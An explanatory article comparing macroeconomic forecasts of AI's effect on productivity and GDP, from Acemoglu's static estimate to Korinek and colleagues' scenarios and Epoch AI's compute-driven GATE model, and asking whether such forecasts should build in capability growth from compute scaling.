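# Should macroeconomic models of AI build in capability growth from compute scaling?

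## What does it mean to build AI capability growth into an economic model?

Macroeconomic models of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much the technology will add to the output of a country or of the world. In forecasts published since the launch of ChatGPT, AI adds between about 0.1 and about 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). These forecasts are mostly of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. If AI adds 0.1 points, it doubles in 33 years, and if AI adds 30 points, it doubles in two and a half.

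Part of the spread in forecasts comes from comparing different measures. The estimates in the table that Cunningham (2025) compiled for *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* range from 0.07 percentage points a year, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from *GATE* (2025), a model built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year average for total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States, meaning output per unit of capital and labour combined. GATE's figure is the growth rate that world output reaches by 2035 under the model's default settings, and Epoch AI advises against reading such results as precise predictions. These differences in measurement do not fully explain a gap of more than four hundredfold.

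The forecasts also make different assumptions about AI capability, meaning what an AI system can do at a given cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Some economists measure the capability of existing systems and hold it fixed. Others assume it grows on a schedule they choose, and a few calculate its growth from investment in computing power and research.

### The chain from spending to output

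Any forecast of AI's effect on GDP covers spending, compute, capability, automated tasks, adoption and output, whether or not the forecaster spells them out.

Spending on AI buys compute, the computing operations used to train and run AI models. The paper on GATE puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Epoch AI wrote the paper, at about $30,000 and its speed at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. That comes to roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year for each dollar, a ratio called the hardware's price-performance. (Operations cost more in large data centres, which also need cooling, power and fast connections between chips.) In the studies that Epoch AI cites, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.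 A developer that runs four times as many operations, with methods that need half as many for the same result, has eight times the effective compute.

Researchers describe the step from compute to capability with scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating an AI model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the compute and data used to train it. Training is a fixed cost because the developer can copy the trained model repeatedly. Running the model (inference) uses compute every time. Scaling laws predict performance on tests, so an economic modeller needs a further assumption about how test scores relate to performance on paid tasks.

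AI's ability to do a task cheaply adds nothing to output until firms use AI for that task. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and uses after it becomes available, has often taken decades. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), explains one reason diffusion is also hard to see. Firms must first retrain staff and redesign their work. National accounts record the cost of that effort but do not count the result as investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. Syverson and his co-authors found that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade.

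The last step is from adoption to output. Some of that output then pays for more chips and research, so the chain can become a loop. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that data-centre investment has climbed sharply and adoption has grown rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But they judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far.

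Forecasters start at different points in this chain. Static forecasts start from exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up as judged at a given date, and work forward through adoption to output. Scenario builders start from capability, or from the tasks it opens up, and specify how these will change. Compute-centric modellers start from spending and let effective compute determine which tasks AI can do. Short-term forecasters at banks often need only the spending, because building a data centre counts towards GDP even if its machines never raise productivity. The 2027 outlooks gathered in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* treat AI mainly as an investment boom past its peak growth, and their forecasts for US growth range from 1.9 to 2.5 percent.

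### From tasks to GDP

Most of these forecasts add up AI's economic effects in the same way. In a task-based model, people or machines do each of the many tasks that produce output, and AI makes some of those tasks cheaper. By Hulten's theorem, productivity across the economy then rises, to a first approximation, by the percentage cost saving on the affected tasks multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy.

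A worked case comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. Labour earns 60 percent of income in their model. In the middle one of their scenarios for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of labour's tasks, weighted by pay. Firms actually use it on 40 percent of the occasions when those tasks arise, and each time it cuts the cost by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. The gain in TFP is therefore about

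0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or 3 percent. GDP in the same scenario ends up 8.3 percent above its path without AI. The difference arises because automated work calls for more capital, and the extra capital produces output of its own. A TFP forecast and a GDP forecast can thus describe the same future with numbers almost three times apart.

Capability enters this multiplication mainly through the 30 percent and the 0.45, which depend largely on what AI can do, while the 40 percent depends on diffusion. An economist who holds capability fixed can still project years of gains as more firms adopt AI. But once AI is in use on every one of those occasions, the same calculation gives 0.081, or about 8 percent, and the gain can't grow further unless AI becomes able to do more tasks or to do them more cheaply.

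### Three treatments of capability

Suppose a machine checks documents for $8 each. People charge $10 to check a mortgage file, $5 for a lease and $1.50 for an expense claim, so at first the machine is worth using only on mortgage files.

In a *static forecast*, the cost stays at $8. Banks may take ten years to install the machine everywhere, and productivity rises during that time, but people permanently continue to handle leases and expense claims.

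With an *exogenous capability path*, the modeller assumes that the cost will halve every two years. The machine takes over leases after two years and expense claims after six. Nothing that happens in the modelled economy can speed this up or slow it down.

To model *endogenous capability growth*, the modeller specifies a rule instead of a schedule. Suppose the cost halves each time the manufacturer's total spending on development doubles, and that total is $1 billion today. The cost then depends on how much the manufacturer invests, which may in turn depend on how many documents it expects the machine to check.

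| Years from now | Static | Exogenous path | Endogenous, spending $1bn, $2bn, then $4bn | Endogenous, spending $1bn every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 | $8.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.67 |
| 6 | $8.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

If investment keeps doubling, the endogenous rule and the exogenous schedule give identical costs, but they differ when something disturbs investment. If spending stays flat, for example, the machine in the endogenous model still costs $2 after six years, and people go on checking expense claims. An endogenous model can therefore be used to estimate the effects of a credit squeeze, a tax on chips or a fall in investors' confidence on AI costs, which a fixed schedule cannot. It does not necessarily produce faster growth, and its estimates will be wrong if its rule is wrong.

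Existing models fall into the same categories. Acemoglu's estimate is static. Korinek and colleagues use an exogenous path. They assume how the share of affected tasks, the diffusion of AI and the gain per task will develop up to 2030, along with the proportion of AI use that replaces workers and the number of new tasks created for people. In the online tool that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, visitors enter their own predictions about AI capabilities and see the resulting economy. The scenarios described in *The Economics of Transformative AI* take a simpler exogenous approach and set an arrival date, with AI that has sweeping economic effects emerging after either 5 or 20 years. Capability growth is endogenous in GATE because investment raises effective compute, which widens the set of tasks that AI can do.

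An economic model can produce very high growth even if it takes AI capability as an input instead of determining it within the model. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 on an assumed capability path.

### Level effects and growth effects

A forecast that AI will "add one point to growth" can mean two things for an economy that would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year. AI could make the economy 10 percent more productive, spread evenly over ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent. Economists call this a level effect. Or AI could add one percentage point to growth every year permanently, which is a growth effect. The two are practically indistinguishable for the first decade, and by the end of it both have raised output by about 10 percent. The gain from the level effect then stays at 10 percent, while the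 gain from the growth effect reaches 22 percent by year twenty and 63 percent by year fifty.

*Generative AI at the crossroads*, a Brookings working paper, says the light bulb had a level effect, meaning that it raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but the boost faded once the market was saturated. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) contrast such inventions with two kinds whose effects on growth last much longer: general purpose technologies, such as electricity, which find uses across the whole economy, and inventions that improve the process of inventing. Even general purpose technologies have had moderate effects compared with the boldest AI forecasts. Syverson puts their past contribution at 1 to 1.5 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth for a decade or two.

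Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a total over ten years, while the 18 percent growth in some of Anton Korinek's scenarios is an annual rate. AI Frontiers compares the two directly and describes a 25-fold difference, but the ratio is about 250 when both are annual rates.

A static forecast on its own yields a level effect, because the gains stop when diffusion is complete. Whether AI can also raise long-run growth depends heavily on research. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) argue in *Machines of mind* that if the knowledge workers behind technical progress became 20 percent more productive, productivity growth would rise from 2 to 2.4 percent in perpetuity. The 2026 paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues finds a much smaller effect. In its model, ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a one-time increase in research eventually raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run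 growth rate. If GDP rises by 5 percent and research keeps its share of GDP, TFP growth rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues call these research effects a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways in which research could speed up automation. In this model, a lasting boost to growth requires research input that keeps growing faster than before, which AI that keeps improving could provide.

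### Whether to model capability growth, and whether to use compute

Economists face two separate decisions. The first is whether a forecast should let AI improve at all. Holding capability fixed may be a harmless simplification over two years, but over twenty it amounts to predicting that AI will stop improving in any way that matters to the economy. The second, for those who let AI improve, is whether to derive that improvement from compute. Korinek and colleagues don't, and their model has a single kind of capital that does not distinguish computers from other machines. Epoch AI does, because it finds few better predictors of AI progress, though it acknowledges that its framework omits the availability and quality of data and represents all algorithmic progress with a single number.

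It is also possible to expect rapid capability growth without expecting rapid economic growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already under way but still regard 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes such forecasts as unavoidably joint forecasts of capability and diffusion. It attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to their differing expectations about AI's economic effects, and less to how fast they expect AI to improve.

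## What do mainstream forecasts assume about future AI capability?

Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's table, and several later forecasters borrowed its method and some of its numbers. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu calculates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. The often-quoted figure of 0.71 percent comes from an April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

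### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of GDP in affected tasks by the average cost saving on them. The formula leaves out the movement of workers and machines between tasks when a new tool makes one task cheaper. This omission causes little error for small improvements, because firms in a competitive economy have already placed workers and machines where they earn the most, so moving a few of them barely changes total output. The formula is the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them finish sooner.

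The formula becomes less accurate as savings grow. Acemoglu assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5, so a task's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper. If the cost of a task that makes up 10 percent of GDP falls by half, its share drops to about 7 percent, and a further saving of the same proportion has a smaller effect. The error is slight for effects as small as those Acemoglu estimates.

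### The four numbers behind 0.66 percent

Acemoglu takes his measure of exposure to AI from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate, on a five-step scale, how much of each of 19,265 tasks AI could do. The tasks come from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues produced one set of ratings for language models as they stood and a wider set for language models combined with software that developers had yet to build. Acemoglu uses the wider set, counts only tasks of which AI could do more than half, and weights occupations by their share of US wages. This gives an exposed share of 20 percent.

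Doing an exposed task with AI can still cost more than paying a person. Acemoglu bases the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate on Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, the software that interprets images. He reads their estimates as implying that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed vision tasks within ten years. He applies this figure to every kind of AI because he has no other source, and concedes that this is "not an innocuous step". He therefore estimates that AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of the economy.

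Acemoglu takes the saving on each task from experiments published in 2023. Noy and Zhang gave white-collar workers writing tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and those with ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-service staff with a custom AI assistant resolved queries about 14 percent faster. Acemoglu averages the two and treats the result, 27 percent, as the saving in labour costs. He leaves out an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, then powered by a version of GPT-3, finished a task 55.8 percent faster. Copilot's developers had trained it extensively for such tasks, and he doubts that the result carries over to other work. Including it would raise the final estimate to 0.89 percent.

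Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the industries that do the exposed work, so a 27 percent saving on labour lowers total costs by 14.4 percent. Multiplying everything together gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.16 percent over the decade, or by up to 1.56 percent with a large investment boom. Both figures include the investment that higher productivity would encourage.

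Only the 27 percent figure comes from observing people work with AI, and they used tools from 2023 or earlier. The 23 percent figure excludes any later fall in the cost of AI. The 20 percent figure is forward-looking because it includes software that did not yet exist, but it is GPT-4's judgement of task descriptions, and nobody has measured it in a workplace.

### Why Acemoglu does not assume faster progress

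Acemoglu cites a projection by Besiroglu and Hobbhahn (2022), published by Epoch AI, that the cost of computation will fall by 22 percent a year. He leaves this trend out of his main estimate because AI systems also need programming and data, which cheaper chips do not provide, and because he sees inherent limits in the current design of AI models. He also considers a case in which computer vision becomes 10 percent cheaper every year, a rate he calls "quite aggressive". In that case, the profitable share rises from 23 to 30 percent, and the TFP gain rises to about 0.9 percent.

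This check covers cheaper AI but not more capable AI, because the list of exposed tasks and the saving on each stay the same. Even if every exposed task became profitable to automate, the formula would give only 0.20 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent over ten years. A larger effect would require AI that can do more kinds of work or save more on each task, and Acemoglu does not test the effect of technical progress on either.

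Acemoglu expects slow progress on new kinds of work, and he explains why by distinguishing tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard. He calls a task easy if success is plain to see and depends on a simple set of actions, as in boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because many past events could explain the cough and no large, reliable collection of correct diagnoses exists. An AI model would have to learn from what doctors usually do, so he expects it to perform about as well as an average doctor.

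With a statistical model trained on tasks that his assistant sorted by hand, Acemoglu classes 72.6 percent of exposed work as easy. No one had measured savings on the hard tasks, so he assumes that AI cuts their labour costs by 7 percent, half the customer-service figure, or 3.7 percent of total costs. The estimate falls to

0.046 × (0.726 × 0.144 + 0.274 × 0.037) = 0.0053,

or 0.53 percent. The adjustment removes only 0.13 percentage points from a ten-year total, so the 7 percent guess hardly matters to the result. The argument about learning matters more, because it is a reason to doubt that the list of exposed tasks will grow quickly. It depends on developers being unable to score results in such work. If they could train a model on records of which patients recovered, for example, diagnosing a cough would become easier to learn.

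Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effects on science, because he considers large-scale advances unlikely within ten years. He omits new products and new kinds of work, which he acknowledges mattered for electricity and the internet, but he thinks AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. He regards 0.66 percent as a ceiling because firms adopt new technology slowly. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and he cites research in which digital technologies took at least 20 years to show up clearly in productivity.

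### The Penn Wharton forecast

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's formula but lets some inputs improve. It estimates that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

Arnon's exposed share is 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's, although both use ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The difference comes from the middle step of the five-step scale, which covers tasks where AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of the work. Eloundou and colleagues also gave this step a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean 50 percent and excluded the tasks. Arnon counts them as 70 percent exposed. He also gives more weight than Acemoglu to tasks where AI could do 90 to 99 percent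 of the work. Putting 40 percent into Acemoglu's formula, with everything else unchanged, doubles the ten-year gain to 1.3 percent, a bigger change than Acemoglu found when he tested rapidly falling costs.

Arnon starts from the same 23 percent of exposed tasks, so AI initially affects just under 10 percent of GDP. He projects that this share will grow to around 15 percent over two decades, partly because more tasks become profitable to automate and partly because the exposed industries grow faster than the rest of the economy. He also projects that the labour-cost saving per task will rise from 25 percent to 40 percent "over the coming decades". He bases his timeline for AI adoption on past workplace technologies, which reached 40 to 50 percent of workers within a decade of their first mass-market product and spread more slowly after that.

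These improvements account for more than half of the eventual gain. Arnon does not state labour's share of costs in his headline figures, but if it is 0.535, as in Acemoglu, full adoption of AI at today's savings would raise TFP by about 1.2 percent (0.092 × 0.25 × 0.535). With the later values, the gain would be about 3.2 percent (0.15 × 0.40 × 0.535), close to Arnon's result for 2055.

Even so, AI improves slowly. Work that cost $100 in wages before AI costs $75 with current tools and $60 decades later. AI's contribution to annual growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032 and then fades as fewer firms are left to adopt. Better AI keeps adding to output after that, but too slowly to make up for the drop in new adoption. The permanent addition to growth, just under 0.04 points, comes from the changing mix of industries.

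### Forecasts from banks and international organisations

In one of the forecasts that Cunningham summarises, Briggs and Kodnani (2023) of Goldman Sachs assume that AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, excluding outdoor and physical work. They estimate that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years. Those ten years begin only after widespread adoption. In the historical pattern they cite, productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology. Their forecast therefore may not cover the same decade as Acemoglu's.

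Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate AI's effect on productivity in two ways. First, they re-examine the evidence on each part of Acemoglu's formula and find a median gain in TFP of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his estimate. Second, they compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rises by about 0.8 points a year if AI matches the US digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and by 1.3 points if it matches electrification in Europe in the 1920s. The second method needs no assumption about what AI can do, but it indirectly allows for improvement, because electric motors and computers became better and cheaper while firms were adopting them, and the historical growth rates include the benefits.

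At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth. They assume a cost saving of 30 percent on each task and trace the effects through industries that buy from one another. When one industry's products get cheaper, the industries that buy them benefit, but industries with slow productivity growth come to make up more of GDP, which slows overall productivity growth. Their scenarios differ in how easily spending and resources move between industries, and one assumes expanded AI capabilities. In a 2025 paper with Laengle, they extend the method to the G7 and estimate labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for the countries most exposed to AI, such as the United States and Britain.

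Two estimates for Europe follow Acemoglu closely. Misch and colleagues (2025), at the International Monetary Fund, use an exposed share of 19.9 percent and Acemoglu's figures of 23 and 27 percent among their main parameters. They expect productivity in Europe to rise by about 1 percent over five years. They chose five years instead of ten because the framework does not capture AI's long-term, transformative effects. Bergeaud (2024), in a paper for the European Central Bank, had GPT-4 assess 16,937 tasks in 220 professions. His baseline for the euro area is a gain of 3.5 percent over ten years, or 2.9 percent after adjusting for each country's readiness to use AI.

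| Forecast | Estimated gain | What the forecaster holds fixed | What improves, and by what rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66% higher after 10 years (US) | 23% of exposed tasks profitable; 27% labour saving | Exposure includes software not yet built, with no growth after that |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity growth up just under 1.5 points a year for 10 years after wide adoption (US) | AI handles tasks up to difficulty 4 of 7 | Adoption, on a historical pattern |
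| Aghion and Bunel, from history | Productivity growth up 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | No assumption about AI's abilities | Productivity, at the pace of an earlier technology |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | TFP growth up 0.68 points a year (median) | Their own values for Acemoglu's inputs | No rule for improvement |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points a year (US) | 30% saving per task | Depends on the scenario; one has expanded capabilities |
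| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year (most exposed G7 countries) | The 2024 method | Pessimistic, baseline and optimistic scenarios |
| IMF, 2025 | Productivity about 1% higher after 5 years (Europe) | Inputs close to Acemoglu's | No rule for improvement; shorter horizon |
| ECB, 2024 | TFP 2.9% higher after 10 years (euro area) | GPT-4's assessment of tasks | No rule for improvement |
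| Arnon | TFP and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 (US) | Exposure ratings for each task | Labour saving rises from 25% to 40%; affected GDP from under 10% to 15%; adoption follows past technologies |

Summaries of these forecasts often get the figures wrong. An investor chart in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, less than half of what they found. The same chart gives Bergeaud's estimate of AI's effect on the level of productivity as 6 to 12 percent, but his figure is about 3 percent.

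Other summaries treat an assumption as a finding. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. They then calculated the effect on output and inflation, and found GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years. Cunningham's table lists this result as 2.5 points of extra annual growth. The calculation is useful for showing how productivity gains spread, but it provides no independent evidence that the gains will be large.

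### Projections made in 2026

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress. Its earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, described how AI could affect the economy and called the direction, size and timing of the effects on the budget uncertain. CBO's February 2026 projections include an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year from AI, which makes output 1 percent higher in 2036, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026). The think tank Third Way says the 0.1 points are added growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which CBO attributes to greater investment in AI and greater use of it.

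In January, CBO (2026) listed generative AI adoption among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, and in its February outlook it expected productivity to grow faster as adoption widens. Neither text mentions more capable AI as a source of growth. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its 1 percent is a central estimate, whereas Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is an upper bound.

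AI adds little to CBO's growth projection. CBO expects potential GDP, the output the economy can sustain, to grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. Growth slows because productivity growth weakens, even though the later period includes the year when AI's contribution peaks in Arnon's forecast. In a CBO scenario described in the Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), productivity grows 0.5 points a year faster than in the agency's main projection, and federal debt levels off at 113 percent of GDP. CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI alone, but the scenario shows how much the public finances could depend on AI's contribution to growth, which the agency now puts at 0.1 points.

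Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since 2024. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg 2026), published in June 2026, he said that AI would raise TFP by about 0.55 percent and GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. His 2024 figures were 0.53 percent for TFP, with hard tasks included, and 4.6 percent of tasks. Lichtenberg reports no new experiments or calculations behind the 2026 numbers, so they aren't evidence that Acemoglu's inputs still describe the AI that firms can buy.

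### Do these forecasts assume that AI stops improving?

Critics often say that mainstream forecasts assume no further progress in AI, which is largely true of the saving on each task. Acemoglu holds this saving at 27 percent, so a firm in 2034 saves as much on a task as people did with ChatGPT-3.5 and an early customer-service assistant. The IMF economists use the same number, and those at the OECD use a similar one.

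The accusation is less accurate for the range of tasks. Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks accounts for tools that nobody had built when he wrote, and the OECD economists include a scenario with expanded capabilities. The accusation is wrong about Arnon, who raises both the saving and the affected share of GDP. But he chooses the pace of these increases himself, as the builders of scenario models do, and does not link it to AI spending or past capability gains.

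The method can also produce a large result. If AI took over all of the 40 percent of work that Arnon counts as exposed and saved 40 percent of the labour cost, Acemoglu's formula would give a TFP gain of 8.6 percent, thirteen times Acemoglu's own estimate. The formula is less reliable for a gain that large, and a forecaster would still have to say how soon it could happen. But Misch and colleagues have already varied exposure, by representing strict regulation as a 50 percent cut in exposure to AI in the tasks, occupations and industries that it covers. That cut could lower Europe's productivity gains by more than 30 percent. A forecaster could run the same calculation with exposure rising each year instead.

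It is harder to say how fast the saving per task should rise, because the studies that Arnon and Acemoglu use can't show whether savings grow as AI improves. Arnon's starting value of 25 percent, from seven studies, is close to Acemoglu's average of 27 percent, from two. This is weak evidence that newer tools save no more than older ones, because Arnon's list includes both of Acemoglu's experiments and several of the others also tested early tools such as GitHub Copilot and GPT-4. Researchers also measured different outcomes, including speed, the number of tasks completed and, in one study, whether job applicants were more likely to be hired after an algorithm improved their CVs.

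The forecasters respond differently to the criticism that they leave out major advances in AI. Arnon cautions that such advances could change his estimates significantly and promises to update them. Misch and colleagues forecast only five years ahead, so the omission matters less. Acemoglu defends leaving them out. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which could do practically any task that people can. He doubts that such systems are near, because current models can't read social situations or connect ideas whose link is not obvious, and they fail where human judgement matters most. He therefore accepts that far more capable AI would overturn his forecast. But his reasons for doubting that it will arrive concern what models can do now, and a ten-year forecast also depends on how fast they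 are improving.

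## Can a forecast allow for better AI without modelling compute?

An economist can assume how fast AI will improve and then calculate the effects on the economy. Arnon does this with two numbers, the saving per task and the share of GDP affected. Korinek and colleagues use five, in a model that also covers wages and unemployment. Neither approach requires a theory of what makes AI better, so both avoid uncertain assumptions about chips, algorithms and scaling laws.

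### Five inputs and three scenarios

Production in their model combines many tasks, such as reviewing contracts. Each task consists of many occasions, such as the review of one contract, and AI can handle some of these while people handle the rest. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, as in Acemoglu. If AI helps lawyers cut the cost of reviewing contracts by 10 percent, for example, firms order about 5 percent more reviews for a given level of total output. Half of the labour that AI saves goes into the extra reviews, and the other half is freed for other work.

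Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of US workers. They leave out robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The share of affected tasks and the rate of AI use follow S-shaped curves. The gain per use is constant in the modest scenario and rises steadily in the other two. The last two inputs stay constant throughout.

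| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs* | | | | |
| Share of all labour tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions on which firms use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each such occasion | 35% to 57%, by scenario | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
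| New human tasks per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | | |
| GDP above the path without AI | | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth (2% without AI) | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The last two inputs have no direct effect on TFP, but they matter a good deal for GDP. To a first approximation, AI raises output per worker in the substantial scenario by

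0.054 + 0.068 − 0.020 − 0.015 = 0.087,

or about 9 percent, close to the exact result of 8.3 percent. The 0.054 is the cost saving on work done with AI (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, with the gain in logarithms). The 0.068 is the contribution of machines that take over work from people, after allowing for new human tasks. Spending then shifts back towards the work that people still do, which takes away 0.020, and a 4.6 percent rise in the cost of renting capital takes away another 0.015. If AI only ever assisted workers and never replaced them, TFP would rise by the same 3 percent, but the same approximation gives a GDP gain of only about 5 percent.

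### Where the inputs come from

Korinek and colleagues take the share of tasks that AI affects today from a study of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The study measures how much of each occupation's working time goes to tasks with significant Claude use, counting assistance at half weight. The average is 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others. The figure is a proxy for AI use in general, since Claude is one of several AI assistants. It also comes from the same company as the paper.

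For the rate of use, they start with US Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They lower this to 10 percent because firms that have adopted AI use it for few tasks, and not every time those tasks come up.

Korinek and colleagues assume the values for 2030. For the share of affected tasks, they use the low end, the middle and a point near the high end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which also underlie the forecasts by Acemoglu and Arnon. So even in the extreme scenario, the share of tasks that AI can affect in 2030 rests on judgements about early language models and the software that developers might build around them. The assumed rates of use (20, 40 and 60 percent) are a compromise between the rapid take-up of chatbots and the slow spread of earlier technologies.

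The gain per task is the clearest example of how little the data establish. Trials and studies of leading firms suggest productivity gains of 35 to 57 percent, but an estimate from conversations with Claude implies that people work about five times as fast. The gain stays at 35 percent in the modest scenario. In the extreme scenario, it rises part of the way towards the Claude estimate, more than doubling productivity on affected tasks.

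Korinek and colleagues have some evidence for the remaining inputs. Users delegate the whole job in about half of conversations on Claude's consumer site and about three quarters of uses through its programming interface, which suggests a range for the share of AI use that replaces workers. Past research found about as many new human tasks as automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as many over the next 30 years. The modest scenario continues the more recent pattern, and the extreme scenario has no new human tasks.

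### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Korinek and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions and that none of the three can yet be ruled out. They use the scenarios to compare the consequences of different expectations about AI within one model. Peter McCrory, a co-author, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

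They also chose the scenarios to match the range of existing forecasts. By their account, the modest one is close to Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial one resembles forecasts from banks and consultancies in 2023, and the extreme one belongs with models of AGI, including GATE. The gap between 1.6 and 32 percent therefore reflects existing disagreement and is not new evidence about who is right. The modest scenario matches Acemoglu's estimate only loosely, since it slightly exceeds his highest figure for GDP and does so in six years instead of ten.

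### Why compute is not separate from other capital

The only reason Korinek and colleagues give for using a single kind of capital is simplicity. But compute still influences their assumption that the supply of capital grows by 3 percent when its rental price rises by 1 percent. This is a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They justify it by noting that much of the capital doing cognitive work will be compute, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install within a year or two.

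The results depend heavily on this choice. With a response of 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21 percent above the path without AI. If the supply of capital is unlimited at an unchanged price, it ends up 43 percent above. Investors' willingness to pay for data centres could double the effect on GDP without any change in what AI can do.

In reality, more data centres would probably also change what AI can do. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, but none of the extra capital makes AI more capable, unlike in Epoch AI's GATE. Korinek and colleagues say any gains from self-improving AI are "hard-coded" into the path they chose for the gain per task.

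### Korinek and Suh's automation index

Anton Korinek's earlier work with Donghyun Suh comes closer to modelling compute. They rank tasks by complexity, roughly the amount of computation a machine needs to do them, and define an automation index as the highest complexity machines can handle. People do the tasks above it. Korinek and Suh let the index rise exponentially because computing power grows steadily. But they choose its growth rate themselves, and nothing in the modelled economy can change it.

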